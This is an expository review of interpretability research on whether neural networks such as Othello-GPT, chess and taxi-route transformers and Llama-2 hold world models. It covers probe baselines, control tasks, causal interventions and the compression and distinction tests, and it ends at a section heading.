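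Even a complete success would not have answered the country-membership objection. If the probe's direction is a sum of country features, moving Tokyo along it makes the city's representation less Japanese and more Argentine, which would change the scores as observed. To avoid this problem, one could move a city within its own country and ask the model which of two towns is nearer, or which lies further north.

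### A fixed map and a changing board

Paris has the same coordinates in every text, so a model can store them during training and retrieve them when it reads the name. The colour of the disc on E4 in Othello differs between games and can change with every move, so a network has to compute it from the moves so far. The vector for the token E4 can't contain the colour because it is the same in every game. Barenholtz's comparison therefore weakens the evidence for maps but not the Othello results.

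A fixed map also has no transition model for researchers to find, because nothing on it moves. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that their representations aren't a dynamic world model and describe them as an ingredient of one.

Some newer experiments require the model to work out positions. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained language models on descriptions of how places lie relative to their surroundings, and a probe could then recover the coordinates of places it had not been fitted on. The probe was nonlinear, so it may have done some of the computation itself. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also used a nonlinear probe, on models tuned for geography. The probe's errors kept falling almost to the last layer, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's results levelled off halfway through the layers. The 2026 paper's prompt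 asked for the coordinates of a described place, so the probe may have been reading the answer that the model was about to write.

For a language model, the closest equivalent of a game board is a scene that exists only in the text. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of where objects stood relative to one another. Linear probes could decode the objects' positions, and the researchers report, based on interventions, that the models use those positions. The probes could not have read an object's position from a fixed vector for a word like "cup", because a cup has no usual position.

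The evidence on real geography still comes largely from Llama-2 and other models that are several generations old. Barenholtz recommends testing with places whose described location differs from what their names suggest. For example, a researcher could tell a model that a town with a Japanese-sounding name lies just north of Madrid. If a probe then placed the town in Spain, and the model gave sensible distances from it to other cities, the position would have to come from the text, not the name.

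## How much does an accurate probe prove?

Barenholtz predicted each place's coordinates from the average for its country, and these predictions were more accurate than those of probes on the largest Llama-2 model. A high probe score can therefore mislead even when researchers fit and test the probe correctly. The probe may compute the answer itself, the property may be easy to guess, or the network may never use the information that the probe reads. Researchers also choose the labels, and the wrong labels can give a false picture of how the network represents information.

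### When the probe does the computing

A large enough probe can work out a property that the network never computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Its main example was part-of-speech tagging. The probe receives the vector that ELMo, an early language model, computes for a word in a sentence, and must label the word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories.

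A control task keeps the same vectors and 45 labels but makes the correct answers random. Hewitt and Liang drew one label for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. If "ran" gets the adjective label, every "ran" in the text is labeled an adjective. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

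| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorize a random label for nearly every word. Much of its 97.3% accuracy could come from recognizing words and memorizing their usual part of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real labels but lowered it by 12 points on the random ones. Fitting the probe on less data or penalizing large weights could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, didn't reliably help, though it was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time.

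Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help the probe on both tasks.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for this problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because the best solution to them is pure memorization. In a control task, "love" always has the same label, even though it is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The objection applies to board games too, because a probe's ability to memorize a random label for each move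 is little evidence of whether it could compute which discs flip.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones, was misleading. Its probing method reached 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A vector that clearly identifies a word makes the word's random label much easier to memorize, so accuracy on random labels can come partly from the network's vectors. Control tasks rely on the assumption that it comes entirely from the probe.

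One alternative is to measure the probe's effort as well as its accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or many parameters makes the message longer. The paper argues that this measure removes the need to tune the size of the probe.

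Another control randomizes the labels but preserves a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning lead to the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state occurs. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps that shortcut and removes any other connection between states and labels. All 50 of the paper's main probes did better on the real labels. For Othello, one could shuffle whole boards among positions with the same move number. A probe that had learned only how full the board usually is by move 30 would do equally well on the shuffled boards.

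The Othello result with relative labels is fairly safe from this problem even without such a control, because the probe was linear. But a linear probe can still score well by adding up simple facts about the moves, so how easy the board is to guess also matters.

### When the property is easy to guess

Garg argues that a probe's score means little until one knows two other numbers. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from a simple summary of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best score that anything could reach from the full input. He calls the gap between them the headroom, and measures how much of it the probe recovers:

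U = (R − F) / (C − F).

R is the probe's score, F is the floor and C is the ceiling. U is negative if the probe does worse than the simple summary, 0 if it does equally well, and 1 if it recovers everything the input determines.

In Othello the ceiling is 1, because the list of moves determines the board. To estimate the floor, Garg tested how much of the board can be predicted without working out any flips. He fitted predictors to three summaries of the moves, each with more information than the last, and compared them with linear probes on the original Othello-GPT. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 46% of the time.

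| What the summary contains | Floor | U, black/white probe | U, mine/yours probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 or 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

The last summary describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. Its floor is 0.80 for absolute labels and 0.81 for relative ones. More than half of its correct answers are for empty squares, and its accuracy on occupied squares is only about 65%.

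The linear black/white probe is 74.5% accurate and the linear mine/yours probe 98.6%. Putting these values into the formula gives

(0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.055 / 0.20 ≈ −0.28

for black and white, and

(0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.176 / 0.19 ≈ 0.93

for mine and yours. Garg's own values, −0.30 and 0.92, differ slightly because he used floors with more decimal places.

The black/white probe therefore does worse than a predictor that ignores flips. The nonlinearity of the predictor behind the floor doesn't fully explain this, since a linear predictor given the same summary reached 76%. The mine/yours probe is wrong on 1.4% of squares, compared with 19% for the nonlinear predictor, so it eliminates more than 90% of the errors that come from ignoring flips.

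The result depends on the choice of floor. Against the simplest summary, the black/white probe appears to recover a third of the headroom. Garg acknowledges that a summary with rough rules for flipping would raise the floor above 0.81 and lower the 92%. That floor would be worth computing because Lin and colleagues think the network itself relies on such rules, including their rule about moves at A4.

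The quality of the probe also matters. Garg's nonlinear black/white probe was 89% accurate and recovered only 45% of the headroom, but he fitted it on only about 4,700 positions per square and treats his scores as lower bounds. Li and colleagues reached 98.3% accuracy with the same labels and far more data. If we put that figure into the formula, nonlinear probes recover over 90% of the headroom.

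Garg also computed floors for Gurnee and Tegmark's maps using only the spelling of each place name. A predictor that counted short letter sequences reached an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York City, where many names contain a borough or number that reveals the location. Probes on the largest Llama-2 model close about three quarters of the gap between the floor and a perfect score for the world and the United States, but only 4% for New York. Their New York score of 0.36 is within the margin of error of the floor, so it can't support the suggestion that larger models form a map of the city.

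Spelling is a much lower baseline than Barenholtz's country averages because the two test different claims. The spelling baseline tests whether the model adds anything to the letters of the name, while country averages test whether it encodes more than the country. Researchers could choose the baseline that makes their result look better, so Garg recommends choosing it before looking at the probe's score.

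Interpreting a probe's score can depend as much on the ceiling, the highest score the data allow, as on the floor. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which requires estimating how much the studies really differ. When he moved to a different kind of data, the probe's score for a quantity that depends on this estimate fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about those differences. The share of the range between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered was 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after, so the lower score doesn't show that the network's representation got worse.

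In Othello and chess the moves always determine the board, so missing information can't explain a probe's errors. It might explain some of them for the blind navigation agents of Wijmans and colleagues, because an agent that has walked along one wall of a room can't know where the other walls are. Even a perfect memory of its observations wouldn't produce a perfect floor plan. The 32.5% overlap of the decoded maps may therefore be closer to the best possible result than it looks, but nobody has calculated what the best possible result is.

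### When the network doesn't use the information

Baselines and control tasks can't show that a network uses the information a probe reads from it, so researchers test this with interventions. But editing a network puts it in a state that its own computation didn't produce, which can make an intervention succeed or fail for the wrong reason.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common kinds of intervention move activations outside their natural distribution. Simple geometry explains why this happens so easily. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, where no input would put the pair.

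Many of these edits are harmless because the later layers ignore the unusual part. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for normal inputs but affects the output after the edit. They give a small example with four activations, h₁ to h₄, that feed three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

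The network answers A if the three units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. There are two normal A inputs and two normal B inputs. To turn a B into an A, the researchers add the average difference between A and B inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
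| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits change the answer to A. The first does so only through u₃, which no normal input activates, and the second through u₁, which also detects one of the normal A inputs. A changed answer therefore doesn't by itself show that an edit has found how the network recognizes an A. When the researchers moved the first edited input to the nearest point between the two normal A inputs, the answer was no longer A.

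In a real network, nobody knows in advance which successes come from hidden pathways, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added their own to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could become active after an edit. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could see which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them. The models made simple two-way choices, such as "he" or "she" after a sentence about a king.

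On the pronoun task, distance from normal activations was useless as a warning sign, because edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than other successful edits did. A better test was to force the later neurons back into the range they have in normal runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test worked well when individual neurons had left their normal range, but was unreliable when only their combination was abnormal.

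Interventions were riskiest when researchers had optimized them to produce the desired answer. One method searches for the direction in the activations that changes the output most reliably when edited. With most types of planted pathway, 81–100% of this method's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the planted pathway. Without planted pathways, the problem appeared rare in the GPT-2 and Pythia model families, affecting at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task showed signs of the problem, but only when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the genuine direction.

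The Othello edits are less exposed to this problem. Neither Li and colleagues nor Nanda and colleagues searched for edits that would produce particular moves. The edits also had to yield the right list of legal moves for each new board, which is much harder to do by accident than flipping a two-way choice. Boards that no game can reach necessarily put the network in a state that no game produces, but the edits worked about as well on reachable boards. Researchers could test for hidden pathways directly by checking whether the activations of later neurons stay within the range seen in real games.

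Interventions can also have little effect even when the network does use the information. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a language model one at a time and found that another layer partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reported self-repair in a range of models, though it was imperfect and noisy. Removing an important component may therefore change the output very little. Nanda and colleagues suspected something similar in Othello-GPT. This is one reason to be cautious about Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion that most of their chess networks don't use the decoded board.

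Researchers can look for backup components by removing the main ones and then measuring which others have become more important. They can also vary the strength of an edit, because an edit that fails at one strength may have been too small or in the wrong range. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats even a deletion as a push whose size depends on whether the researcher sets a direction to zero or to its average value.

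### When the experimenter supplies the labels

The wrong labels can hide structure, as labelling squares black or white did in Othello-GPT. Labels can also add structure that the network lacks, which is why Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when training their probes. Yuan and Søgaard tried to avoid both problems by comparing networks with each other instead of with a labelled board. They argue that if very different networks learn the same game and develop the same internal structure, it probably comes from the game.

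They trained seven language models on Othello moves and used a technique that researchers had developed for translating between languages without a dictionary:

1. Take two of the trained models and record the vectors that their last layers produce during games.
2. Choose a table of weights, W, that converts the first model's vectors into the second model's space.
3. Train another network, the discriminator, to tell the converted vectors from the second model's own. At the same time, adjust W to make the discriminator fail.
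4. Pair up the vectors that now match best, find the rotation that brings the pairs closest together, and repeat.

The score is the average cosine similarity between the converted vectors and the second model's. No step uses the state of any square. In a supervised version, the researchers gave the procedure the pairs of vectors that came from the same move of the same game, but still no board states.

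The paper's abstract mentions "up to 99% accuracy", but the similarities in its results range from 72.6% to 97.2% for the unsupervised version. These similarities measure how well two models match each other, not how well either one matches the board. Two models could be similar because both represent the latest move, the number of moves played or which squares are occupied, without representing any flips. The paper gives no figures for untrained models, so it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from training.

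Yuan and Søgaard aligned models that had not learned the rules of Othello well. They used versions trained on only 20,000 games, although all seven models' top predictions were illegal less than 0.1% of the time after training on the full synthetic collection. The highest similarity, 97.2%, was between BART and Mistral, whose top predictions were illegal 32% and 34% of the time on synthetic games, so what these two models share isn't enough to follow the rules. The supervised version of the alignment gave this pair only 79.1%, although it used more information about which vectors belonged together. A high similarity may therefore not mean that the procedure matched the right positions.

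Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It shows that different architectures organize their activations in similar ways, without assuming what the board should look like. But it can't show what the models have in common, and it includes no interventions. A useful next step would be to fit a mine/yours probe on one model and apply it to another model's converted vectors. If the probe still predicted the board correctly, the shared structure would have to include the colours of the discs.

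### A checklist for claims about represented states

It makes sense to ask these questions in this order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. What exactly is the claim? It should specify the network, the layer, the property and the kind of input.
2. How well can one predict the property from a simple summary of the input, and what is the best possible score? Researchers should choose the summary before they see the probe's result.
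3. Does a small probe, preferably a linear one, beat that floor? It should do much worse on an untrained network and on control labels.
4. Does it still work where the easy cues fail, such as in random games or regions left out of the fitting?
5. Does editing the state produce the specific output that the new state requires, while random edits of the same size don't? The later neurons should stay within their normal range.
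6. If the probe or the edit fails, have the researchers tried other labels, layers and strengths? A single failure is weak evidence that the network lacks the state or doesn't use it.

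## Can the decoded state be right and the world model wrong?

A probe usually decodes one square or one location at a time, on inputs like those in the network's training data. Even if the probe is always right, the network may not treat the state as the rules require. In Othello, the board and the player to move determine which continuations are legal, regardless of the earlier moves. A network with a full world model should therefore allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state, and different continuations after two that lead to different states.

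### Compression and distinction

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned each of these requirements into a test. Both tests use only a network's outputs and work in any setting with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

In Othello, Black can open with F4 or E3. Either move turns E4 black and leaves White the same legal replies: D3, F3 and F5. The boards are different, but a test of only the next move can't show whether a network distinguishes them. If White replies with F3, Black can then play E3 in the game that opened with F4, but not in the other game, where E3 is already occupied. The distinction test checks whether the network's predictions reflect such differences in which continuations are legal.

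If Black then plays the other opening move in each game, the sequences become F4, F3, E3 and E3, F3, F4. Both lead to the same board, on which White can play D3 or F5. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both sequences.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, implies that for any two truly different game states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, though that sequence may be long. The usual output test, which Toshniwal and colleagues used in chess, checks only the next move, so it can miss these differences. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always gives every column a probability of one seventh predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, although it has no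 information about the board.

Networks give some probability to every move, so the researchers count a continuation as allowed only if each move in it has a probability above 1%. For compression, they sample 30 continuations that the network allows after one history in a pair. The pair fails if the network does not allow any one of them after the other history. For distinction, they look for the shortest continuations that separate two histories. Recall is the share of the true separating continuations that are also separating for the network. Precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that actually separate the two states.

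### The Manhattan taxi network

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides from 2014 and generated directions between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence lists the start, the destination and a series of compass directions. They trained a separate transformer on each of three collections: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that are shortest once random traffic delays are added to the map, and 91 million random walks.

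These networks do very well on ordinary routes. For pairs of start and destination that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of their complete routes are valid. The network trained on shortest routes finds the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe also identifies the current intersection well, but it is right only 10% of the time on an untrained network.

| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
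|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores in the top two rows partly reflect the training data. A network trained only on efficient routes doesn't learn to predict legal turns that lead away from the destination. The random-walk network is a fairer test because any legal turn could come next in its training data. It separates different states almost perfectly, but it treats two routes to the same state differently half the time.

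A compression score of 0.50 may exaggerate how incoherent the random-walk network is. The network scores 1.00 when the continuations are one turn long, and fails only on longer ones. If each of the 30 continuations had 50 turns, a test would check 1,500 turns, and a network that was inconsistent on one turn in 2,000 would fail more than half of such tests. Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that no threshold makes any of the networks coherent, but how far the random-walk network falls short depends a lot on the threshold. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raises the network's compression score to 0.79 and leaves recall at 0.97.

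The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and follows each route along real streets where possible. When a turn matches no real street, the algorithm adds a false street at most half a mile long, choosing the one that lets the route continue longest. The resulting map contains streets labelled northwest that lead east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

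About a fifth of the routes used to draw this map contained an error. To test whether occasional random errors could explain the result, Vafa and colleagues added them to correct routes at the same rate and redrew the map. The new map looked much more like Manhattan. But each random error in this control changes one turn and leaves the rest of the route intact. A network with a correct internal map could lose track of its position and make a series of wrong turns, and the algorithm would have to add false streets to account for those too. The drawing therefore can't show whether the network's internal map is wrong or the network lost its position on a correct one.

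Forced detours show that the problem matters in practice. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination was still reachable. The table gives the percentage of routes that stayed valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
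| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes average just under 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two thirds contain no detour. Almost exactly that share stayed valid, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail. The random-walk network still worked when detours replaced half of its turns. It had more training data than the others, but the network trained on routes with traffic was just as large and was trained on 31 million routes, so the kind of training route seems to matter a great deal.

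### Othello by training set

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The last three columns give the results when random legal moves replace some of the network's own moves.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
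| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to read and edit the board in the synthetic network, which passes both tests almost perfectly. The best evidence for a decoded board therefore comes from a network that also behaves as if it had one.

The championship network's perfect score without detours is surprising, because its top prediction was illegal in 5.17% of positions from real games. At that rate, only about 4% of 60-move games would be legal throughout. When the network chooses every move itself, it evidently stays in positions where it reliably predicts legal moves, and a random move takes it out of those positions.

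Some of the compression failures may not be mistakes. In games between people, the order of the moves can indicate how strong the players are, and Karvonen's chess networks estimate skill from such evidence. A network that does this should give different next-move probabilities after two histories that lead to the same board. A weak but legal move might then be just above the 1% threshold after one history and just below it after the other. The detour tests avoid this problem because only illegal moves count as errors.

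Even nonlinear probes misclassify 9.4% of the championship network's squares, so it is also not a clear case of a correct state with a wrong world model. The random-walk taxi network comes closer, because its decoded intersection is right 99% of the time but its compression score is 0.50.

Balogh and Jelasity avoid a threshold by calling a network sound only if its top prediction is legal after every legal sequence of moves. None of their 24 chess networks is sound. Against an opponent that chose legal moves at random, the network trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games, compared with 11% for the network trained on Lichess games. Their results therefore don't support a general rule that training on random games produces better world models.

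### Detecting broken rules

If an Othello network represents the rules as well as the board, it should react differently to an illegal move. Cao and colleagues tested this on the synthetic network, which had never seen an illegal move in training. They took randomly generated legal games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without outflanking anything, or making a move that only the opponent could legally make. They then fitted linear probes to the activations after the sixth layer. The probes separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy (chance is 50%) and identified which of the three violations had occurred, if any, with 78% accuracy (chance is 25%).

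Cao and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no examples of illegal moves. They measured how far the activations change from one move to the next,

d = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖,

where zₜ is the activation vector at move t, and compared each step with the usual size for that point in a legal game. After an illegal move, the steps tend to be shorter than usual. A detector based on this ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, or about 75% with the features of a sparse autoencoder in place of the raw activations. It is too weak to be reliable. At the best threshold for the raw activations, it catches 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flags 32% of legal ones. It also uses steps from the next few moves, which the researchers copied from the original game. Some of those moves may be illegal on the changed board and contribute to the signal.

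Cao and colleagues' work is a step towards studying how the network represents change, but it doesn't show that the network has a transition model. Whether a move is legal depends only on the board before it, so a network could detect violations without being able to compute the board that follows. They also did not test whether changing the activations would make the network break a particular rule.

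When the network generated 1,000 complete games by sampling from its own predictions, 11.5% contained an illegal move. Vafa and colleagues found far fewer errors in the same network because they always took its top prediction.

### Judging a state by the moves it allows

Square-by-square accuracy can also hide how serious a mistake is. Removing a king from a chessboard leaves 63 of the 64 squares correct, an accuracy above 98%, but the position no longer makes sense. *Tracking World States with Language Models* therefore scores a board by the moves legal on it. The researchers gave GPT-4o the opening moves of 10,000 Lichess games and asked it to write out the position. They then generated random sequences of four legal moves from the position it wrote and counted how many were also legal on the true board. They also did the reverse, checking sequences from the true board on GPT-4o's board.

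Small mistakes compound in this measure. If 90% of the moves at each step are legal on both boards, only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of four-move sequences are legal on both. GPT-4o's score fell from about 0.6 for five-move openings, the shortest, to 0.015 for 50-move openings, the longest. Different instructions might have changed the result.

Vafa and colleagues used a puzzle about seating three people in three seats to find a similar gap in language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other, so its compression score was only 0.21. Both results come from models that are several generations old.

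### What a network learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested how networks generalize when they learn something new in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Suppose we label the sequence F4, F3, E3 with a 1 and fine-tune an Othello network (train it a little further) to predict that label. If the network generalizes by board, it should also predict 1 for E3, F3, F4, which leads to the same board. The researchers call this an inductive bias probe, because inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize in one way rather than another. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it changes the network's weights.

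The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences with the labels of their boards.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.

Two scores summarize the predictions:

R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

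A network that always predicted 1 would have a perfect R but a D of zero, so both scores are necessary. The published values are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table compares networks already trained to predict Othello moves against networks that learned the labels from scratch. Mamba is a newer architecture that, like a recurrent network, carries a memory forward.

| Network | R, untrained | R, trained | D, untrained | D, trained |
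|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Learning Othello made the Mamba and recurrent networks much more likely to treat identical boards alike, but not the transformer. It also made all three networks more likely to treat different boards alike.

The researchers suspected that the networks group boards by their legal moves. The openings F4 and E3, for example, produce different boards that allow the same replies. In the transformer, D was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, the predicted board was often wrong but still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seemed to recover just enough of the board to predict the next move.

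This is good evidence that the networks are biased towards what matters for legal moves, but weaker evidence that they lack a model of the board. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, which could explain part of the difference. The random labels are another problem, because a network that stores each square separately will make similar predictions for similar boards, which the test counts as a failure to distinguish them. The Othello sequences were also at most ten moves long and came from reordering the moves that lead to one board.

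Another experiment in the same paper had a more favourable result. The researchers fine-tuned the networks to predict whether Black or White had more discs. The transformer was 96% accurate if it had learned Othello first, compared with 75% otherwise, even though learning Othello had improved neither of its scores on the random labels. So the network had learned something about the board that it could use for a new task.

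### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from their geometric shapes, but Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravitation that applies to other problems too. The force between a planet and its sun is

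F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law.

They fine-tuned it to predict forces and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

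One objection is that the network couldn't have known the planets' masses. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its path. The researchers partly addressed this by including two correct forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Within a system only the distance changes, so the network mainly had to learn how force varies with distance. The network still failed, and so did another trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other.

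The failure may come from the design of the network more than from learning by prediction. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn that neighbouring values are close together. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that the true positions were hard to read linearly from the vectors learned for these tokens. With simple built-in preferences, such as for smoothness in space and for recent positions, transformers learned a Newtonian model. The amount of history a network can use also affects which model it learns, plausibly because a long history lets it fit the shape of an orbit, while a short one forces it to work out the planet's acceleration.

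### No world model, or part of one?

One reading of these failures is that the networks have no world model. A map should still work after a wrong turn, and a law of gravitation should not change from one sample of solar systems to the next. If a network fails in these ways, the decoded state may come from many local rules that usually get it right, like the heuristics that Lin and colleagues found in Othello-GPT.

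On the other reading, the networks have a partial world model that suits their training. Predicting the shortest route doesn't require knowing how to recover from a detour, and predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the forces. This fits Beckmann and Queloz's view that simple and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in one network. The synthetic Othello network's strong results and the tendency to group boards by their legal moves also support this reading, since a network can't work out those moves without knowing much of the board.

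The partial reading doesn't easily explain the random-walk taxi network, which often made different predictions after two routes to the same state, even though its training rewarded making the same ones. The demands of the task can't fully explain the chess results either, because the networks that Walker and Lyons trained to output the exact board still made mistakes on random games.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could check the decoded state when a network fails. If a probe on the taxi network decoded the wrong intersection after a forced detour, they could edit the activations to encode the correct one. If the rest of the route then became valid, the network would have represented the streets correctly and only its position wrongly. If the probe had already decoded the right intersection and the network still produced an impossible turn, the fault would lie in how it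 represents the streets or in how it uses the position.

Researchers could also vary the training task by training otherwise identical Othello networks to predict one, two or five moves ahead, then repeating the tests on boards that differ by the same number of discs. If the networks have partial models that suit their task, those trained to predict further ahead should confuse fewer boards, and the improvement should appear first on boards that differ only in their later legal moves. If the networks rely on unrelated shortcuts, their mistakes should depend more on the order of the moves than on which boards the task requires them to tell apart.

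## Why does planning need a world model, and do these networks plan?

An agent that plans chooses each action by working out where the candidate actions would lead and comparing the results. A network that only predicts which moves are legal never has to do this. The planning agent can't observe the results of actions it hasn't taken, so something inside it has to predict them.

To plan, an agent needs a state representation, because the same action has different results in different situations, and a transition model to predict those results. It can look another step ahead by applying the transition model again to the predicted state. The agent also needs a goal to compare the outcomes, but the goal is not part of the world model because it only describes what the agent is trying to achieve.

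### Two moves on a small grid

Suppose an agent stands at B2 on a two-by-two grid and has two moves to reach A1:

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | goal | wall |
| **B** | | agent |

The goal is one step up and one step left, so on distance alone both look like good first moves. Moving into the wall or off the grid leaves the agent where it is. The agent can ignore right and down, which lead off the grid, and work out the rest:

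| First move | Position after it | Then up | Then left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | B2 | B2 | B1 |
| Left | B1 | A1 (goal) | B1 |

The agent can fill in this table without moving. Only one of the four sequences reaches the goal, so it goes left.

An error in either part of the world model can spoil the plan. If the state representation lacked the wall, the agent would predict that going up and then left reaches the goal, and it might waste its first move. If the agent knew where the wall was but had no transition model, it couldn't predict that walking into the wall would leave it in the same place. Errors also carry forward, because a wrong prediction for the first move gives the second prediction the wrong starting point.

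The main advantage of planning is that the agent can adapt to a change without learning anything new. If someone moves the wall to B1, for example, the same transition model gives the new answer, up and then left.

Although planning needs a world model, a network can have a world model without planning. Othello-GPT represents the board, but it learned to predict randomly chosen legal moves, so working out where a move leads would not have helped it.

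### Acting well without a model

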